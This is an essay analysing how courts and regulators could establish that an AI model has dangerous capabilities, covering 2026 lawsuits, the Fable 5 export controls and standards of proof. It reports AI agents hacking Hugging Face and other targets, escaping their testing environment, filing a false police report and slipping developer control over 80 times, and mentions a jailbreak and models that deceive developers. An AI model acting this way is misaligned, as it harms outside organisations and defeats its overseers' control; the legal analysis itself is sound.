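| Complaint under California's SB 53 | A nonprofit | OpenAI's own risk rating | OpenAI and paying users | No announced finding |

### The suit to freeze AI development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

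- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- building AGI or superintelligence
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain

The groups also claim that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance because it harms public health and enjoyment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

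Hacking is the easiest of these to prove, because a break-in either happened or did not. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It then alleges that other agents tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Most of the evidence comes from newspapers, which is enough to start a lawsuit, but at trial the plaintiffs would need the companies' own records. The incidents also vary widely in seriousness, and bypassing a paywall does not show that an agent could shut down a power grid.

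The groups want to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. A judge could not easily enforce the first limit, because researchers have no agreed scale of general capability. If Google built a model that was better at programming but worse at medicine, the two sides could plausibly disagree about whether it was "more capable". A limit on the computing power used in training would be cruder, but a judge could tell whether a company had broken it.

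No defendant had responded in court by 13 November. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately reply to reporters. California defendants normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint, so their answers may not arrive until mid-December or later.

The companies may well argue first that these groups have no right to sue. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, provided the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit. If the groups fail on this point, the case will end without any finding about AI.

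### When a company's words count against it

The hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statement when the other side offers it, partly because a party cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself.

The judge has to decide whose statements count as the company's. In US federal courts, an employee's statement can be used against the employer if it concerns the employee's job and was made while the employee held that job. California's narrower rule requires that the company authorized the person to speak on the subject.

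A chief executive ordinarily has authority to speak for the company. Dario Amodei was running Anthropic when he said there was about a 25% chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly", so the nonprofits can probably use the remark against Anthropic, though not against Google or Meta. Some of their other quotations are weaker evidence. Sam Altman said in 2015, some months before OpenAI was founded, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", so he was not speaking for OpenAI. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, long before he started the AI business that SpaceX now owns.

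These statements also do not bind the company the way an admission in its pleadings would, so it can explain or contradict something its chief executive told a journalist.

An admissible statement may still prove very little. Amodei's 25% is an opinion about the future that identifies no event, date or model. Anthropic could stand by it and still deny that any model it has built could help someone make a biological weapon. The nonprofits also quote Anthropic's securities filing, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers write these warnings to cover almost everything that could go wrong, which makes the warnings weak evidence of how likely any of it is.

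California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a suit against OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The alleged admission concerns past events, which OpenAI's records can confirm or refute.

A judge would want to see OpenAI's exact words, because "lost control" could describe an agent that opened one forbidden web page as well as the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta would need to know how many tests the company ran to show how often its agents misbehave, but not to show what they can do.

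Denying that its agents could hack Hugging Face will probably not help OpenAI, because they did hack it. Bonta mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable. The company's warnings that models might carry out cyberattacks are poor evidence that they will, but good evidence that the company knew they might, so the warnings are much more useful for this argument than for proving capability. Bonta says OpenAI has given such warnings for nearly a decade. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment.

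He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI. Under California's rule, their statement is probably not an admission by OpenAI, because the company is unlikely to have authorized them to make it, so Bonta may have to call them as witnesses.

Unlike the nonprofits, Bonta can issue subpoenas before he sues. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes his complaint that OpenAI has handed over little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. So far his legal powers seem to have got him one important number but little of the evidence behind it. Other officials want the same information. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition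 Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Florida has relied even more on what OpenAI said in public. In the complaint that opened the state's case in June, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. He alleges everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has not witnessed it. On 28 September the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The state argued that this is a rare injunction that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

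That argument is weaker than it seems, because a company can want the government to regulate its whole industry without admitting that existing law already requires those rules or that its own model is dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson gave roughly this reply, saying that policies should apply to the entire industry and "not just one company".

OpenAI also said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Bot Mutiny describes this as a reaction to Florida's motion, but Downing (2026), *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, puts the pause in the week before the motion. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove fault with safety measures the defendant took after a harmful event, even if they look like an admission of danger, as this pause does. Otherwise, companies might avoid taking such measures. Florida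 could perhaps still use the pause to show that pausing is feasible, if OpenAI denies it.

Plaintiffs can also use AI companies' public statements about safety against them in antitrust suits. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they conspired in breach of competition law when they publicly agreed to slow down. All four are also defendants in the nonprofits' suit, where the plaintiffs use the companies' public statements to show that they are going recklessly fast.

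### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

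The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about how much it mattered. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also had.

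Independent security researchers could have checked much of this in a few days by running the same technique on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and rating the results without knowing which model had produced them. If GPT-5.5 had done as well, Fable 5 would have added little to what an attacker could already do. The government had a good reason not to publish the jailbreak, but it could have published the ratings. Once Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, outsiders could no longer test it.

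The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals of all countries. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, so even the leaked document contained no finding about capability that anyone could examine.

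Such a finding would have been hard to contest in court anyway. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had used that part of the Act in its dispute with the Department of War. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech sued on such grounds on 23 June, arguing among other things that letting someone use a model over the internet does not "export" it. A court could decide that question without any evidence of what the model can do.

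Commerce began easing its restrictions three days later. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that another letter lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. Lutnick's reason would make sense whether Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak or Commerce had decided that it hardly mattered in the hands of trusted users.

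The withdrawal and return of the models therefore provide almost no evidence about their capabilities. In the supply-chain cases, judges read the government's record before deciding whether to defer to it, but here they had no public record to read.

The government may not publish its next finding either. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary testing framework and, in a passage that the Center for American Progress quotes, denied creating any "mandatory governmental licensing" for new models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June directive was mandatory licensing, with less process than the voluntary framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that the administration had still not released the framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered. A developer cannot easily show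 that its model falls below a secret threshold.

### Laws that use the developer's own thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has reached a threshold for catastrophic risk. Courts therefore mostly do not have to decide whether a model is dangerous. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

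The state therefore has to prove only that the company broke its own rules, much as the Federal Trade Commission could act against DoNotPay without measuring the quality of its documents. But the first public dispute under SB 53 showed that a company's rules can be as unclear as a capability.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as "High" capability for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without extra safeguards that the framework required in case it deceived or sabotaged its developer. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. It also said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

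To decide who was right, a court would first have to interpret the framework. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, it would then need to know how autonomous the model was, which OpenAI had tested only indirectly. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and it does not appear to have announced a finding since. Bonta's November complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies, but the laws named on its front page are the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute.

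OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a "High" rating as a precaution. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so the rating was not an admission that the model was dangerous. Courts should be careful about holding such a rating against a developer. If courts treat a cautious rating as proof of danger, companies have a reason to delay such ratings until they are certain, which is worse for everyone else. It seems fairer to hold the company to the safeguards it promised for that rating and to require other evidence of what the model can do.

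SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although deceiving the developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk counts separately. OpenAI might therefore have lost control of its agents 80 times without having to report most, or perhaps any, of those incidents.

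The European Union gives its regulator more power to establish the facts itself. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to give access to the model, which may include its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

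Developers still set many of the thresholds. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to define levels of risk in terms of capabilities and to say what safeguards each level requires. In the EU, unlike in California, the AI Office does not have to accept the developer's view of which level a model has reached. It also does not have to prove that a model has high-impact capabilities before it can start, because a rule presumes them from the amount of computation used in training.

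Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organizations, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One likely reason is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. Pennsylvania's announcement that OpenAI had "released" the model is therefore misleading, and whether OpenAI had released it could matter most in Europe.

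### A finding made outside any court

The most detailed recent finding about a potentially dangerous capability came from METR, outside any lawsuit. Anthropic gave METR internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the work.

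In some ways this was better than what a court usually gets. METR had a specific question, specialists in the subject, and first-hand records from the only company that had them. It published a reasoned answer within weeks of the period it studied. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has little to gain by criticizing it, so this finding makes the rest of the assessment more credible.

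But METR could not compel Anthropic to hand over anything, and no opponent questioned its methods or offered a rival estimate. Anthropic said it redacted most of the revealing evidence because that evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but a judge would usually let the other side's lawyers and experts read it under a confidentiality order. METR's readers have to trust METR on the points that matter most. Nobody bore a burden of proof, and METR did not have to decide yes or no.

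Five days later, Anthropic gave a yes-or-no answer in an amended securities filing. It said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic said its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

The nonprofits can probably use this statement, since it comes from the company itself and bears directly on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic admits what it expects, which is good evidence of what it knew, but it does not admit that any existing model has sped up research by the amount in the policy. METR's estimate does concern existing models, but a court could combine it with Anthropic's statement only after checking that METR and the policy measure the same kind of progress against the same starting point.

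A cautious company has good reason to act on an expectation, because safeguards may come too late if it waits for proof. The wording also lets Anthropic avoid conceding anything about its present models, and an honest forecast is not a lie even if the speed-up never happens. Investors can still sue over a securities filing if the company did not believe an opinion it stated there, or if leaving out facts made the opinion misleading. If such a claim got past its early stages, a judge could order Anthropic to produce the evidence it redacted at the shareholder's request.

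## Which standard of proof suits a dangerous capability?

A judge who hears that a model might help someone make a biological weapon has to grant or refuse an order, whereas an evaluator such as METR can just publish an estimate. The order may come too late if the judge must first find that the danger is more likely than not, but courts will shut down many harmless models if any suspicion is enough.

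### The costs of being wrong

Decision theory offers a starting point. Let $p$ be the probability that the harmful fact is true, for instance that the model can seriously help someone make a weapon. Let $C$ be the cost of acting when the fact is false, and $H$ the cost of failing to act when it is true. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pH$, so the judge should act if

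$$(1-p)C < pH, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Legal scholars have modeled standards of proof in this way since papers by Kaplan in 1968 and Cullison in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is a probability of 1/2, the ordinary civil standard.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) argues that jurors who applied this threshold would not necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent one they convicted. That ratio also depends on things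 such as how accurate the evidence is.

With a dangerous capability, wrongly leaving the model available usually costs more than wrongly withdrawing it. Suppose that withdrawing a harmless model for a month costs $50 million ($C$), and leaving a dangerous one available costs $5 billion ($H$). $H$ is then 100 times $C$, so the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A judge who thought there was a 2% chance of danger should order the withdrawal, even though the model is very probably harmless.

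### Objections to the formula

A very large claimed harm pushes the threshold towards zero. If the claimant alleges a $10 trillion catastrophe and the withdrawal still costs $50 million, the threshold is one in 200,000. No judge can tell a chance of one in 200,000 from one in 20 million, so a claimant would win by alleging a large enough disaster.

Courts can limit this by refusing to weigh a catastrophe until the claimant offers some evidence of how it would happen. They can also count only the harm that the order would prevent. If other companies sell equally capable models, withdrawing one might prevent only a tenth of the harm. In the $5 billion example, $H$ would then be ten times $C$ and the threshold would rise from 1% to 9%. The dispute over Fable 5 was essentially about how much harm a withdrawal would prevent, since Anthropic said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

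The developer might also claim that a halt would lead to catastrophe by letting a reckless competitor or a hostile government take the lead. If the court accepts both sides' claims, $C$ and $H$ are both enormous and the threshold returns to something like 50%. The developer should therefore have to support its claim with evidence too. A one-in-a-million chance that a month's halt leads to a $10 trillion loss adds only $10 million to $C$, but a one-in-a-thousand chance adds $10 billion, so the court needs to know what a month's delay would change.

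Courts also have no agreed values for these costs. In 2004 Judge Richard Posner tried to calculate whether a particle collider in New York was worth running, given some people's fear that it might destroy the Earth. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, assumed a risk of one in 10 million a year, and arrived at a net loss of $100 million. In 2009 the law professor Eric Johnson redid the calculation with $35,000 for a human life instead of $50,000, and research benefits of $350 million a year instead of $250 million. His guesses were no worse than Posner's, but they gave a net benefit of $1.1 billion. Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that traditional risk assessment works badly for such experiments.

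Such calculations are much too fragile to decide a close case, but many cases are not close. If the evidence suggests about a 30% chance of danger, it makes no difference whether the right threshold is 1% or 10%. A legislature can also settle the values in advance by stating how much risk it will accept.

Kaplow (2011) argues in *Burden of Proof* that the formula weighs only the mistakes in the case before the court, while a standard of proof also affects what people do before anyone sues. A low standard deters harmful conduct but also discourages some useful conduct. This objection may be the most serious one for AI, because developers produce most of the evidence. A company that expects to lose its product over a 2% suspicion has a reason not to run the test that would create that suspicion.

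So the formula is more useful for comparing decisions than for calculating a number. It shows why an order that imposes little burden and can be reversed needs less proof than one that is burdensome and permanent. Who should have to supply the proof is a separate question, which legal systems have answered in at least four ways.

### Proof by the challenger

Whoever wants to stop an activity must usually prove that it is dangerous. The leading American example concerns benzene, a chemical in gasoline and many solvents. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked benzene to leukemia at high concentrations, but OSHA had little evidence about the effects of 10 parts per million. It presumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and set the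 limit as low as it thought industry could manage.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980. Four justices held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing level. Three of them added that the agency had to show such a risk was "at least more likely than not". A fifth justice rejected the limit on other grounds.

This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because the risk the agency must prove can be small. The justices wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor. OSHA could also use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. An AI regulator under the same rule might prove that a model probably raises the annual chance of a massacre from one in 10,000 to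 one in 1,000. It would not have to prove that the model will probably help someone commit one.

Confusing these two probabilities could change the outcome of a case. Suppose the regulator's expert is 90% sure that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000. The judge should compare the 90% with the standard of proof, but the developer's lawyer might point to the one in 1,000 and argue that it is nowhere near "more likely than not".

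The main drawback is delay. OSHA estimated the risk and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, more than nine years after its first attempt. An AI regulator with that burden of proof might not prove its case until long after the model had gone out of use.

### A reasonable assessment of risk

Other courts have let agencies act on a sound assessment of danger without proving that anyone has been harmed. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in steps over five years. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorb lead from food and old paint, and nobody can tell where the lead in a person's blood came from. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive that "will endanger the public health". Manufacturers said this required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm.

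The D.C. Circuit rejected both readings by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority reasoned that danger depends on severity as well as probability, so the law can treat a small risk of a great harm as seriously as a large risk of a lesser one. The risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". The formula gives nearly the same result when $H$ is much larger than $C$, because $C/(C+H)$ is then close to $C/H$, which halves when $H$ doubles.

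The D.C. Circuit relied on a 1975 case about a mining company that dumped waste containing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which nearby towns used for drinking water. The idea that swallowing the fibers caused cancer was an "acceptable but unproved medical theory". That theory was enough for an order against the company, but because the risk was uncertain, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop. The EPA's cuts in lead were also gradual. Judges can likewise respond to weaker evidence about an AI system with a milder order, such as one limiting a model to vetted users.

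Later evidence supported the EPA. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because lead disappeared from gasoline. One good result does not prove the standard is right, since agencies can also restrict things that turn out to be harmless.

The European Union reached a similar position in a case about antibiotics. In December 1998 its member governments, acting through the Council, banned virginiamycin as a growth promoter in animal feed because they feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk. Pfizer, the drug's only producer, sued to overturn the ban.

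In 2002, the court that is now the EU's General Court upheld the ban on antibiotic additives. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) quotes the court's ruling that authorities do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" but may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". They can overrule their scientists only if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. According to the court's press release, a real risk involves some probability of harm, and authorities cannot insist on "zero risk" (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002).

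A court can find an assessment reasonable only if someone has already made one. In both cases an agency or a government had examined the science, and the judges only reviewed that assessment, much as the Supreme Court did in *Baltimore Gas*. This standard therefore suits regulators better than private claimants. It would also have been a poor fit for the 2026 export controls on Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's letter contained no such assessment.

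### Proof of safety by the developer

Nuclear and drug regulators start from the opposite presumption. In a contested hearing on a US nuclear license, an opponent must first raise a specific objection and give some support for it. The company seeking the license must then persuade the licensing board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot allow a reactor to operate without "reasonable assurance" that it will not endanger the public.

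Drug companies also have to supply the proof. In 1960 a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, could not prove that the drug was dangerous, but she kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany had linked it to severe birth defects. If Kelsey had needed to prove the danger, the drug would probably have reached American pharmacies. Congress strengthened the rules in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

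To prove a drug safe, a company has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, not that the drug is harmless. The company normally tests the drug on small groups of people before larger ones.

Researchers have proposed using safety cases for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sets out several such arguments, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) notes that aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long used safety cases and that leading AI developers now mention them in their policies. Feakins wants AI safety cases to draw more on those industries' methods, and works through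 an example about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction.

A safety case has a practical advantage in court because the developer must write down each step of its reasoning, and an opponent can then attack the weakest step. For example, if the developer argues that the model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, the opponent can ask how hard the testers tried to elicit that help.

But a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the plane was safe. An AI developer writing a case for its own product could easily make the same assumption.

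Proving safety is also harder for AI than for a reactor. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but an AI developer may have only a series of failed attempts to make the model do something dangerous, and those failures cannot rule the danger out. People also use a general-purpose model for almost anything, whereas a drug has a stated use. If "safe" meant free of dangerous capabilities, no developer could prove it. A workable rule would require the developer to show that the risk is below a set level, with specified safeguards and for specified users.

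### A presumption that follows from a test result

The fourth possibility is to leave the burden of proof with the challenger until a model reaches a set trigger, and then to presume that it is dangerous unless the developer shows otherwise. The EU's AI Act does something similar, with computing power as the trigger. A test result would be a better trigger because it measures capability more directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have frameworks in which reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls.

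In 1986, California voters passed Proposition 65, which created the kind of rebuttable presumption for chemicals that OSHA had tried to create for itself. Once the state lists a chemical as causing cancer, a business must warn people before exposing them to it, unless the business can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For most of these chemicals, a risk counts as insignificant if lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people.

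A more accurate test justifies a stronger presumption. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 new models have a dangerous capability, and a test correctly flags 45 of them but wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. A flagged model then has a 32% chance of having the capability (45 out of 140). That is too low to prove the capability in a damages claim, but far above the 1% threshold for the one-month withdrawal in the earlier example.

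The test would clear 860 models, of which five, or about 0.6%, would be dangerous. That is just below the threshold. But if weak elicitation made the test miss half of the dangerous models, 2.8% of the cleared models would be dangerous, and passing the test would no longer be a good reason to leave a model alone. The quality of the elicitation could therefore affect the outcome more than the legal standard does.

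The main objection is that companies change their behavior in response to the trigger. Many businesses in California put up Proposition 65 warnings without checking whether they need to, because a sign costs less than proving that the exposure is safe. AI developers might avoid the test or run it badly. The presumption would therefore also have to apply to developers that did not test properly, and someone other than the developer should choose the test.

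### The collider suits

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a good test of these ideas because its opponents alleged the largest possible harm on very weak evidence. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the collider, fearing that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They named as defendants several US agencies and CERN, the European organization that runs the collider.

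In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case against the US agencies. On appeal, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner had no standing, the right to bring the claim, because he had only a speculative fear and not a "credible threat of harm". An order would have achieved nothing anyway, since the US government did not control the collider and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. Neither court decided whether the collider was safe.

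Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed the substance more directly in 2010, when it rejected a complaint from a German citizen who wanted her government to oppose the experiments. It held that the size of the feared damage did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments could cause it, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough. This is a sensible way to handle claims of very large harm, since a claimant must present a minimum level of evidence before the severity of the harm counts.

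Johnson is less satisfied with how courts handled these suits. He argues that judges can and must evaluate such risks, and suggests using qualitative reasoning. A judge cannot check the physics, but can ask how new the theory is, how often similar work contains mistakes, whether the scientists work in a culture that discourages dissent, and what they stand to gain.

The history of CERN's safety argument gives this approach some support. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 new theories suggested that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might. CERN then relied on the prediction that any such black hole would evaporate, until a prominent physicist questioned the theory behind it. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano pointed out that cosmic rays hit dense stars with at least as much energy as the LHC produces,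 and that the stars survive. From this they concluded that there was no risk "of any significance". Although the evidence had not improved, a CERN safety group then wrote that there was "no conceivable danger", and another committee claimed that the work excluded any possibility of danger.

The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have explained why a judge should care about mistakes in such arguments. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the expert's argument is sound, then

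$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose an expert calculates that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the expert's argument is flawed, and a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about one in 10 million. That is roughly 100 times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same problem arises when an AI developer claims that the risk of catastrophe is tiny.

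Still, a flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. The LHC has been colliding particles at high energy since 2010 without harming anyone outside it, and the astronomical evidence for its safety was good. A judge who treated the loss of the Earth as an infinite harm would have stopped the experiment on any nonzero probability. Johnson did not say whether a court should have stopped it. Doubts about the experts' culture could justify asking CERN for an independent review, but on their own they would be a weak reason to shut the collider down. In a thesis on injunctions against catastrophes, Arvidsson (2023) counts the lack of disinterested experts among the main obstacles for courts. An independent review would need such experts too.

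Courts can get better evidence about AI than about the black-hole theory, which could only be tested directly by running the collider. Researchers can test most steps towards an AI catastrophe without causing one. For example, they can measure whether a model finds vulnerabilities on an isolated network, or whether it helps novices with a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. A claimant who had access to a model and offered no such evidence would have a weak case.

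### Matching the standard to the decision

No single standard suits every dispute about a dangerous capability, because $C$ and $H$ depend on what the court or regulator is about to do.

| Decision | Who should prove what | How sure the fact-finder should be |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for past harm | The injured person proves the capability and that it contributed to the harm | More likely than not |
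| Temporary halt | The challenger offers specific evidence of a serious danger | Well below 50%, and lower for a short, cheap halt |
| License | The developer proves that the risk is below a level set in advance | More likely than not |
| Criminal penalty | The prosecution proves what the defendant did and knew | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The ordinary civil standard of proof suits a damages case, because the harm has already happened and wrongly holding the defendant liable is about as bad as wrongly clearing it. Missing logs may justify a presumption against the defendant, but the size of the disaster does not make the defendant more likely to have caused it.

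Courts already use something close to the formula when deciding whether to order a temporary halt. California judges consider how likely the claimant is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on the other. But they cannot grant a preliminary injunction unless there is some possibility that the claimant will win. European judges did much the same with the antibiotics. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a judge refused in 1999 to suspend the ban during the lawsuit because he could not rule out a very serious risk to public health.

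This kind of halt is worth ordering mainly if someone uses the time to test the model. Otherwise the judge will know no more at the end of the month than at the beginning, and may be tempted to keep extending the order. Each extension adds to the harm the halt does, so each should require stronger proof. The freeze that four nonprofits requested in November 2026 would cover every more capable system and has no obvious end date. That is much closer to a permanent ban, so the plaintiffs should have to prove a significant risk to the ordinary civil standard, as the three justices wanted OSHA to do.

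In a licensing system, the developer has the model, the staff and the profits, and it can usually wait a few weeks for an answer, so it is reasonable to place the burden of proof on the developer. But only a legislature should do so, because this requires deciding which models need a license and how much risk is acceptable. A judge who set these rules during a lawsuit would be making the policy choice that the Supreme Court would not let OSHA make.

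A criminal conviction can send someone to prison, so the standard of proof should be at least as high as Blackstone's ratio implies. If the offense is lying to a regulator about a test result, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant lied, but it may not have to prove that the model could have caused a catastrophe.

### Testers, secrets and expiry dates

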